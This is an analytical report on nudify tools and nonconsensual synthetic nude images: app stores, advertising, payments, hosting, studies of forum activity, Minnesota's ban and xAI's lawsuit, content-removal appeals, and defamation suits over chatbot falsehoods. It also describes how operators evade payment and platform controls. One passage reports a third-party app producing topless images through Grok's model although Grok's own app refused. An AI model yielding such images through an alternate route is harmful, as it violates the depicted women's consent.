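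Guides shared by 4chan users contained torrent links to 156 models of 141 female celebrities. That is less than 1% of what Civitai once offered, though models may also have moved to places the researchers did not search. One commenter complained that he could no longer find models of two celebrities. Removing the models from Civitai probably made ready-made models harder to get, but largely did not affect people who can train their own. It also does little to protect a private person such as a classmate, because few people would have uploaded a model of her and a nudify tool needs only one photograph.

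### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit sexually explicit apps, and Google specifically bars apps that claim to undress people. But in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make sexualised images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). Each company then removed more than two dozen apps.

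The group's follow-up in April, *Dangerous by Design*, tested whether the stores helped people find such apps. Staff searched for seven terms, including "nudify" and "face swap", and tried the top ten results for each on AI-generated images of fictional women. Eighteen of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could show the women nude or scantily clad. Both stores also displayed advertisements for such apps, and their autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of them.

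The nudify apps found in these searches had 483 million lifetime downloads and $122 million in revenue, according to an analytics company. The download figure greatly overstates how many people used the apps to make nude images of someone, because it includes everyone who installed a face-swap or photo-editing app for another purpose, possibly before the app could make nudes. Revenue averaged about 25 cents per download, so most users probably paid nothing.

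Apple removed 15 apps after this investigation and Google removed seven. The best sign of wider enforcement is in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online abuse. Its researchers easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. The stores may have removed the apps or only stopped showing them for those search terms. Either change would make it harder for a casual user to find one, but neither would catch an app marketed as a clothes changer.

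Some developers changed their apps instead of losing their listings. Two apps that had produced nudes in January showed women in bikinis when the Tech Transparency Project tried them again. Another app produced a topless picture using xAI's Grok, although Grok's own app refused such requests. The developer said he had not known that Grok could do this and that he had tightened the settings. A company that sells access to its model could prevent such cases by applying the safeguards in its own app to apps built by outside developers.

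### Advertising, promoters and search

Platforms control advertising directly, because they review advertisements and take money for them. Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms during 2025. One reason is that advertisers can easily replace a blocked account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that pages with stock or AI-made profile pictures had run identical advertisements more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

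Operators also use spam to avoid advertising departments. The institute cites Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which identified about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or fake, that had promoted a single nudify service since April 2025.

Other promoters are ordinary users working for commission. One site claims to have paid them more than $2.6 million, at up to 40% of revenue, which would mean they brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found that 1,021 of the 1,543 users who mentioned a commercial nudify app had also posted a referral link, which typically earned them free credits. Mentions of the most-mentioned app fell sharply when it changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel these rewards. The fall suggests that much of the promotion depended on the rewards, though people may have used the app just as much. Reddit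 could block referral links without reviewing any images.

To see how people reach the tools, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used traffic estimates for the ten most visited sites from December 2025 to February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
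| Social networks | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

YouTube sent 1.82 million of the visits from social networks and X sent 1.3 million. The institute found YouTube videos that promoted nudify apps and offered discount codes. YouTube told WIRED that its rules against such content also cover links to other sites.

The ten sites would lose less than 4% of their visits if social networks removed every link to them and nobody who used those links found another way in. This figure probably understates the networks' influence, because someone who sees a tool on YouTube and types in its address later counts as a direct visitor. Search engines could make a larger difference. In the institute's tests, simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned nudify tools on the first page. Many appeared in articles recommending the "best" ones, including one on a crochet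 website. If search engines delisted only the tools, these articles would still appear. Six AI chatbots, including Grok, refused to list such tools when the researchers asked.

### Payments

Ding and colleagues note that a group representing state attorneys general has written to payment companies about their role. Refusing to process payments for a nudify tool would not necessarily stop the student, because most of these services offer a few free pictures before charging and he needs only one. Payment restrictions have more effect on heavy users and on the money available for promotion.

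The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scanned 181 sites for the names and code of payment companies and detected Square on 39 of them, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19. The companies may not have handled payments for all of these sites, because a site can display a familiar logo to look trustworthy. When researchers examined 28 sites more closely, they found that card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The buyer sees an ordinary card form but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the buyer's bank may never learn what the payment was for.

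One site with more than a million estimated visits a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited "dealers" to take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App. It advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Telegram could cut off their income by blocking them from receiving Stars, though the operators could then ask for cryptocurrency.

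Pressure over payments can still change how a company behaves if it wants to remain a legitimate business. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* notes that Civitai paused card payments and turned to cryptocurrency in May 2025, the month it removed models of real people. The loss of card payments may have contributed to the removal, but so may the Take It Down Act, which became law that month.

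### Hosting and domain names

Many nudify sites depend on the same few companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of 181 sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attacks, and 65 registered their domain names through Namecheap. Google issued the security certificates for 58% of the sites. The institute does not suggest that these companies knew what they were supporting.

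If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites, it would disrupt more than half of them at once, but many could return quickly because they use standard web software that runs on almost any host, and some operators keep spare domains. The researchers found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, judging by identical site icons. Providers would have to act together and keep checking for replacements.

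Withdrawing a service can still close a large site for good. On 5 May 2025 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The closure let researchers measure how much of the activity moved elsewhere.

### What happened on other forums after MrDeepfakes closed

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined 4chan and two other sites where people share or request synthetic NCII. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid publicising them. Their data cover 48 weeks from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, a week before MrDeepfakes closed, and they treated the two events as a single shock.

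A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a forum may have been growing anyway. The researchers instead used the synthetic-control method, which estimates what would have happened without the shock. For each deepfake subforum, they took other pornographic subforums on the same site and combined them into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake subforum before the shock. The expected number of posts in week *t* is

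*w*<sub>1</sub>*Y*<sub>1*t*</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*Y*<sub>2*t*</sub> + … ,

where each *Y* is the number of posts in a comparison subforum and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the expected number.

Suppose a deepfake subforum gets 130 posts a week before the shock, and two comparison subforums get 200 and 100. Weighting the comparison subforums by 0.3 and 0.7 gives a total of 130. If they then grow to 220 and 110, the same weights give an expected 143 posts for the deepfake subforum. If it gets 240, the estimated effect is 97 extra posts a week. Real studies fit the weights to many weeks of data instead of one.

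To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison subforum as if the shock had affected it. They ranked all the subforums by how much worse the prediction became after the shock. The *p*-value is the affected subforum's rank divided by the number of subforums tested.

| Series | Average weekly difference from the expected number | Rank | *p*-value |
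|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake subforum: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfake subforum: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
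| 4chan, "Adult Requests": posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases are large relative to the subforums' average weekly posts on Website A (about half) and 4chan (about a third), but smaller on Website B, where the 103 extra posts are about a tenth. The 4chan result is statistically weaker because only ten subforums were ranked, which makes 0.1 the lowest possible *p*-value. The researchers read 1,000 randomly selected opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic NCII, most of them apparently about private individuals.

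The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not collapse after the shock, but weaker evidence that the shock caused the increases. The increase on Website A began in mid-March, before either event. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British online-safety deadline on 16 March. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which disrupted the comparison with the period just before the shock.

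Better AI tools could also explain the increases. They would raise the number of posts in a deepfake subforum but not in most of the comparison subforums, and the method would count the difference as an effect of the shock. The size of the increases makes this explanation more plausible. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier by the end, its former users cannot account for most of the increase.

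The study also can't show whether the total amount of synthetic NCII rose or fell, because it covers only sites that survived. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and 600 of those posts move elsewhere, the surviving sites grow while the total falls by 400 a week. The study can't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure either. It ended almost eight months before the Act required platforms to remove reported pictures, so it doesn't measure how well that requirement works.

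### When a closure reduces the total

Other closures have had mixed results. In February 2018, Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, and MrDeepfakes launched about a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on two large American sex advertising sites that closed in 2018, around the time new laws passed. Within months, sites outside US jurisdiction had significantly more advertisements and visits.

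Some studies found that bans reduced activity and abusive language on the platform that imposed them. In *Do platform migrations compromise content moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead followed two banned Reddit communities to their new websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, although one showed signs of becoming more toxic. One was a political forum and the other a misogynist one, so the results may not apply to people seeking sexual images.

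The difference probably depends on how easily people can find a substitute. A community loses members when it moves because some never learn the new address or don't care enough to follow. Someone who wants a fake nude doesn't need a particular community and can use any tool that works. Closing a tool should therefore reduce abuse more if search engines, app stores and advertisers also make substitutes harder to find. No study described here has tested this combination.

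### Suing the operators

Lawsuits can do more than a platform's refusal to deal with an operator, because a court can order the operator to stop and pay penalties. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. However, Meta's suit targeted only one company, and Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in autumn 2025.

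Finding the right defendant is often the hardest part of a lawsuit. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 80% of the 181 domains hid their owners' identities, and it could identify only 14 companies. One of the busiest sites had registrations in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. The site used one company to collect customers' money and another to provide the service, so a plaintiff could win against one and find that the other held the assets.

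### Banning the tools

A law against supplying nudify tools lets prosecutors and regulators act before a victim finds a picture. It can also give app stores and payment companies a clearer reason to refuse to do business with suppliers.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudify tools. It also contains the 48-hour removal limit that the government promised in February. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images, described earlier, is too new to have measurable results.

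Minnesota's ban has faced the most serious legal challenge. Lawmakers passed it by a combined 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's "intimate part" when the original photograph did not. Penalties can reach $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused three times to suspend the law. In his September ruling he found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited so long to sue, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) explains. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended enforcement while xAI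 appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). None of these rulings settles whether the law is constitutional.

xAI's main complaint is that the law covers too much. According to Fortune (2026), the company objects that the ban applies even if the person depicted consented or made the image, and that its definition of an intimate part includes body parts people routinely show in public. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* gives xAI's examples of shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear.

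The company also objects that the law has no safe harbour to protect companies that make a good-faith effort to prevent such images. It calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 of them could owe $50 billion. Even a service that blocked 98% of 10,000 forbidden requests could owe up to $100 million for the remaining 200 images.

Masnick (2026), a critic of xAI, makes a similar argument in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, comparing the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, a test that requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law met this test because it applied only to intentional sharing without consent, defined the images precisely and had seven exemptions, including ones for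 journalism, medicine and education. Masnick thinks the new ban is far too broad to meet it.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that xAI is attacking the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones, and the state argues that xAI has not come close to doing so. In the state's view, a court could protect a picture of a shirtless man if such a case arose and still leave the ban in force against tools that digitally undress classmates.

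The state may win on that point, but the law would be safer with an exception for consent and a defence for companies with effective safeguards. The European ban includes versions of both. Adding them would do little to weaken victims' protection against dedicated nudify tools, whose operators neither check consent nor try to prevent abuse. A general-purpose service could use the defence only if it showed that its safeguards worked.

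Better drafting would not stop operators from hiding abroad. A Minnesota court can impose a penalty on xAI, which does business openly in the United States, but it would find it harder to collect one from an anonymous operator with a company in Belize. Enforcing a ban against such operators depends on app stores, search engines, payment companies and web hosts refusing to serve them.

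## Correcting wrongful removals and bans

Removal rules, hash lists and bans also affect people who have done nothing wrong. For example, the *Transparency Report* of Appeals Centre Europe (2026), which reviews disputes between users and social media platforms, describes how Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer challenged the removal in December 2025, the centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

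### How lawful content gets caught

Some wrongful removals start with a false notice. A man can report his former partner's commercial pornography as non-consensual to cut off her income, perhaps by posing as her representative. Copyright notices have a longer record of such abuse. Butler (2026), in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, describes politicians using them to remove critical news coverage from search results.

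Other mistakes are honest. A classifier may flag a breastfeeding photograph, or a moderator may misread a joke in a language they barely know.

A mistaken entry in a shared hash database does more damage than one platform's mistaken removal, because every participating platform may block the picture. Even if one copy is restored, the next upload will match again until someone deletes the hash from the database or tells each platform to ignore it. The person who posted the picture may not know which database caused the block. The database's operator can't freely reveal who submitted the hash, because that person may be a victim.

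Deadlines add to these errors because, under rules such as the Take It Down Act's, removing a picture is legally safer for a platform than leaving it up. Removal is also cheaper than review. If, for example, having someone examine a report costs $5 and the platform earns a few cents from the reported post, removing the post without reviewing it saves money even if most reports are false.

The volume of notices can also make careful review impossible. Microsoft reports that its search engine Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses in the copyright removal requests it processed in the first half of 2026, an average of about 16 addresses a second. Most of these requests may have been justified, and the figure covers only requests that met the legal requirements. But if 0.1% of the accepted addresses were mistakes, Bing removed about 254,000 lawful pages from its results.

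### What three laws offer the person who posted

| Step | US copyright law (DMCA) | Take It Down Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the poster | Required if the platform wants protection from the poster's claims | Not required | Required, with reasons |
| Objecting | Counter-notice to the platform | No procedure required | Free internal complaint for at least six months |
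| Restoring the content | 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice, unless the complainant sues | No procedure required | Without undue delay if the complaint succeeds |
| Outside review | Federal court | No special route | Certified dispute bodies, or a court |
| False notices | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | No specific penalty | Platforms must suspend people who often send clearly unfounded notices |

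Under the DMCA, the platform removes the material and notifies the user who posted it. The user can then send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. It must include the user's name, address and consent to be sued. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant, who must go to court to keep the material down.

This procedure has gaps even for copyright disputes. The material stays offline for at least ten business days after the counter-notice, so a notice sent two weeks before an election can keep a critical video offline until the vote. The counter-notice rules apply to companies that host a user's material, so they give a news site little help when a search engine delists its article.

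The procedure would be worse for victims of NCII. An abuser could send a counter-notice, and the victim would have about two weeks to find a lawyer and sue, possibly under her own name. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left counter-notices out of the Take It Down Act to spare victims further harm.

The Act, as passed by the U.S. Congress, protects platforms only for good-faith removal "based on facts or circumstances from which the unlawful publishing" of an intimate image "is apparent". A platform that removes every reported picture without looking at it might struggle to show that unlawful publishing was apparent. But a poster would have to sue to test this, and would need a legal claim against a platform whose terms of service probably let it remove almost anything.

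Under the European procedure, the poster disputes the removal with the platform, so the person who reported the picture doesn't have to sue anyone or reveal her address. The platform can't leave the decision on an internal complaint entirely to software. Small companies are exempt from the rules on internal complaints and outside dispute bodies, but they must still give reasons for a removal.

### How often appeals succeed

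Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that European users contested 165 million moderation decisions through internal complaints and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. This matches the almost 50 million reversals reported in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Users who lose an appeal to the platform, or who don't want to rely on the platform, can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and lets users submit disputes for free. It asks the platform for the content and judges whether the platform's decision followed its rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

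| What users challenged | Cases decided | Decided in the user's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of all kinds, through platforms' internal complaints in the EU | 165 million | About 30% |
| Decisions of all kinds, at Appeals Centre Europe after it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Removed posts only | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up after a report | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

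The figures in the last three rows are included in the 2,907. The centre overturned 111 of 229 removals for adult nudity or sexual activity, the category closest to NCII.

These figures leave out Appeals Centre Europe's most common result, a default decision for the user because the platform didn't supply the content. This happened in 7,378 cases, or 72% of the centre's decisions. Adding those to the 1,714 reversals after review would give a success rate of 88%, but that rate would mostly measure how often platforms failed to cooperate. Suspended users fared worst, because the centre received the relevant content in so few of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes that it could review less than 3% of them.

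A favourable ruling may also change nothing, because platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to comply. The centre still lacks consistent data on compliance. It knew of platforms carrying out only a handful of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes that three civil society groups had brought over content left online. Decisions took 65 days on average. A photographer could wait that long to get a portfolio restored, but the decision would come too late for a post about next week's election.

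The centre also doesn't hear disputes about CSAM, impersonation or copyright, so it doesn't review some of the most damaging accusations a platform can make.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The share of appealed removals that are overturned can be much higher than the share of all removals that were wrong, because people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly affected users appeal, there are 4,000 justified appeals. If 0.5% of the others appeal, there are another 4,900. A perfect reviewer would then overturn 4,000 of the 8,900 appealed removals, or 45%.

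In general, if *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, and *w* and *c* are the shares of wrongly and correctly affected users who appeal, a perfect reviewer overturns

*ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*).

The same overturn rate can therefore result from very different error rates. The selection is even stronger at an outside body, which reviews only cases where the user found it and the platform handed over the content. The 59% at Appeals Centre Europe shows that a user with a plausible case has good reason to appeal, but it doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong.

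To estimate the error rate, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of all removals, including those nobody contested. A platform could do this each month with a few thousand posts and publish the result.

### Appealing a ban from an AI service

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Claude users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and that the company overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans mentioned earlier, although some of the appeals may concern bans from before that period.

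Neither the lower figure nor the higher one is an error rate. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed every wrongful ban that was appealed, there would have been 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of the total. Many people may have opened another account or switched to a competitor instead of appealing. The company doesn't break appeals down by the reason for the ban, so readers can't tell whether the reversed bans were for suspected abuse or for something else, such as a traveller seeming to be in an unsupported country.

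According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, a banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. The company promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. Users banned for breaking its usage policy can still export their data, which matters to someone with months of work in their conversations. Data export is a sensible minimum for any AI service, though it doesn't restore access for people who need the tool for their job.

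An appeal can't fully repair a wrong report to the authorities. Most of Anthropic's child-safety reports rest on hash matches, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how many of those matches proved mistaken. If a company discovers such a mistake, it should reopen the account and send a correction to NCMEC, which may already have passed the report to police. People can't contest a report they don't know about, but a company can't routinely warn suspects without endangering investigations. Having a trained person check the file before reporting it therefore protects users better than an appeal afterwards.

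### The argument over the Take It Down Act

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' charity, was among the Act's most notable critics. Its president, Mary Anne Franks, had drafted a model federal law on NCII in 2013 and welcomed the criminal provisions, which use much of her wording. But Williams (2025), in *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"*, reports that she called the removal provision a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped. For example, false reports could fill the queue in which genuine victims are waiting.

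Digital-rights groups made a broader case. *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a letter to senators from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and 11 other organisations, raised these objections:

- The removal process lacks the exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern that apply to the criminal offence.
- The deadline pushes platforms towards automated filters, which also remove lawful content.
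- The Act has fewer safeguards than copyright law, which people already abuse to silence critics.
- Services with end-to-end encryption can't see what users send, so they would have to break the encryption or face a duty they can't meet.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which signed the letter, added that small services in particular won't have time to verify claims. Miers (2025) accepts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that NCII is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics could also cite a remark by President Trump: "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

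Supporters replied that delay was already harming victims. In a memorandum to the House of Representatives, Bond (2025), a lawyer and former Justice Department official, cites a mother who said Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove AI nudes that a classmate had made of her daughter. NNEDV, an American network against domestic violence, says in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that delay adds to the harassment and the threats to victims' jobs, housing and safety. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found deepfakes of herself, told Williams that young women targeted in this way "couldn't wait another moment".

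Bond also answered the objection about exceptions by arguing that the Act, which takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that lets victims sue, also takes on that law's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. His argument is unconvincing, because those exceptions are in a separate provision that limits lawsuits, and the Act adopts only the definition. The lack of exceptions matters even when a notice is truthful. If a politician sends a staff member an unwanted nude picture and she publishes it as evidence, he could honestly state that he didn't consent to its publication and ask a platform to remove it.

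Delay is a strong argument against any rule that makes a victim prove her case before removal. It is a much weaker argument against allowing an appeal afterwards, because the victim loses no time if the picture stays hidden until a reviewer has decided. A penalty for knowingly false notices wouldn't slow removal either, though Congress would need to word it so that victims don't fear punishment for an honest mistake. The House nevertheless rejected an amendment against false reports, then passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. Platforms can still offer appeals voluntarily.

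Nobody appears to have publicly documented any misuse of the Act's removal process since it took effect in May 2026. This is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because platforms don't have to tell posters why they removed a picture or publish any figures. Pfefferkorn, in Techdirt, wants platforms to disclose whether they allow appeals and to name the companies that submit requests on behalf of others, a business she expects to grow. Naming them could reveal a firm that sends doubtful requests to many platforms at once.

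### Hiding content during review or leaving it up

Hiding a reported sexual image before reviewing it makes sense even if many reports are false, but the same may not be true of other content. If wrongly hiding a political video for an hour does four times as much harm as leaving a harmful one up for an hour, hiding first is better only if more than 80% of reports are valid.

| Reported content | Better rule during review | Main reason |
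|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a real person, or suspected CSAM | Hide it from everyone | Viewers can save it, and later removal won't reach their copies |
| Advertisement that uses a cloned voice or face to ask for money | Pause it | Victims may never recover their money, while an honest advertiser can resume |
| Claim that a post defames someone | Leave it up | The report alone rarely shows who is right |
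| News, satire or criticism close to an election | Leave it up and review it urgently | Restoring it after the vote is too late |
| Account with one disputed post | Restrict the post, not the account | A suspension also blocks everything lawful the user does |

The first rule needs to be adjusted for commercial pornography, because a false report can cost a performer a day's income. A site that already holds her identity check and signed release can compare them with the report within minutes and hide the picture only if something doesn't match. For disputed factual claims, a platform can stop recommending a post or add a warning while it investigates. Users also need a way to appeal these measures, and Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about them in March 2026.

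Whichever rule a platform chooses, it should record that a reviewer has cleared a picture. Otherwise, someone who wants the picture gone can report it again each time it returns and keep it hidden almost permanently. The platform should hide a cleared picture again only if a new report contains new evidence, such as proof that the signature on a release is forged.

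## Getting correction or compensation from the AI company

Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer has a harder complaint to make than a photographer appealing the wrongful removal of one picture, because there is often no post to take down and the chatbot's next answer may contain a different falsehood.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that he complained several times and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. According to his legal complaint, an overview in June 2026 again stated that he was serving life without parole, and another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".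 He has not yet proved any of this in court.

### Four repairs and their side effects

The crudest fix is to block the person's name, so that the service refuses any question or answer containing it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. A block stops every version of the accusation that includes the name, but it also hides true information about the person and anyone who shares the name, so voters lose a way to look up their mayor. A question that describes him by his job may still get around the block.

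A narrower remedy is a filter that checks each draft answer about the person and withholds it only if it contains the false claim. The filter has to recognise paraphrases, and it may suppress accurate reports that the person is suing over the claim. It also does little about new falsehoods, since a filter for "life sentence" would let through an answer calling the person a "kingpin". If 40% of draft answers contain the false claim and the filter catches 95% of those, about 20 of every 1,000 people who ask will still see it.

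If the service searches the web before answering, the error may come from a page it retrieved. The page's publisher can correct it, or the service can stop using the page, though it then also loses the page's accurate information. Neither fix helps if the pages are accurate and the model misreads them. Keene says that the Wikipedia article Google cited did not contain the claim about his life sentence.

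Training the model further on correct information can correct the error in every app that uses the model. However, this is slower and can unintentionally change its answers about other people, and the error may return in the next version. It also does not change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A company can filter out the false answer immediately, then check the sources and add the case to the tests it runs on each new model. If it asks the model 300 varied questions and gets no false answers, the true rate of false answers is probably below 1%, but only for similar questions.

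### Where the main disputes stand

| Dispute | Type of outcome | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Judgment | For OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settlement | August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Filed claim | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Filed claim | Returned to Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | Filed claim | Part survived in September 2026; amended in October |
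| Two Munich publishers v. Google | Interim court order | For the publishers, May 2026; Google planned to appeal |
| noyb's complaints about OpenAI | Complaints to regulators | No final decision as of March 2026 |

In an American defamation case, the claimant must generally show that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed. If the claimant is a private person, fault usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

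Radio host Mark Walters lost on almost every point when he sued OpenAI for defamation. ChatGPT had summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and wrongly stated that Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, the journalist had seen warnings about errors, doubted the answer and found within 90 minutes that it was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters admitted he had no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

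He also argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things is negligent in itself. The court rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error, no matter how careful the developer had been. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Eric Goldman's blog warns that such a weak case gives limited guidance for later ones.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google's results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. There had been no such lawsuit, and Google's correction tools did not help. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company does not appear to be a public figure and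 appears to have evidence of real losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled.

Wolf River still has to prove that Google was careless and that it lost those customers because of the AI answers. Its complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. That could be the evidence of carelessness that Walters lacked, since an operator could check whether a cited page supports a claim before displaying the claim. The parties will also dispute the size of the loss. Wolf River put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million in March 2025 and its total damages at $110–210 million three months later.

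### Does a complaint prove that the company knew?

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta and then Google over false claims by their chatbots. The Verge's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled and hired him to advise on political bias in its AI, and that he is seeking $15 million from Google. His complaint against Google lists 22 statements, including false accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record.

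Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements at issue date from 14 August or later. A Delaware judge cited these letters when she refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She said they distinguished his case from that of Walters, who had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false. But she had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true, and at this stage Delaware law requires only that success be possible. To win, he must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the answers acted with actual malice.

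Starbuck must also prove that other people read the statements. His complaint relies on output from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he treats the chatbot as unreliable except when its output helps his case. The judge let the allegation stand for now, but Starbuck will need better evidence, such as Google's logs or testimony from readers.

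The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, written for Reason, that a company could be liable even under the actual-malice standard. It would have to know that its software regularly produces specific false statements about someone and fail to take prompt, reasonable steps to stop them. This is hard to apply because the false statements change. If a complaint covers only the exact claim it names, Keene's 2025 letters about a life sentence may not help him with the "kingpin" claim in 2026. But a rule that a complaint covers any false statement about the person would require the company to check every future answer about anyone who complains. A court could instead require reasonable checks of answers on the same subject as the complaint, such as the person's criminal record.

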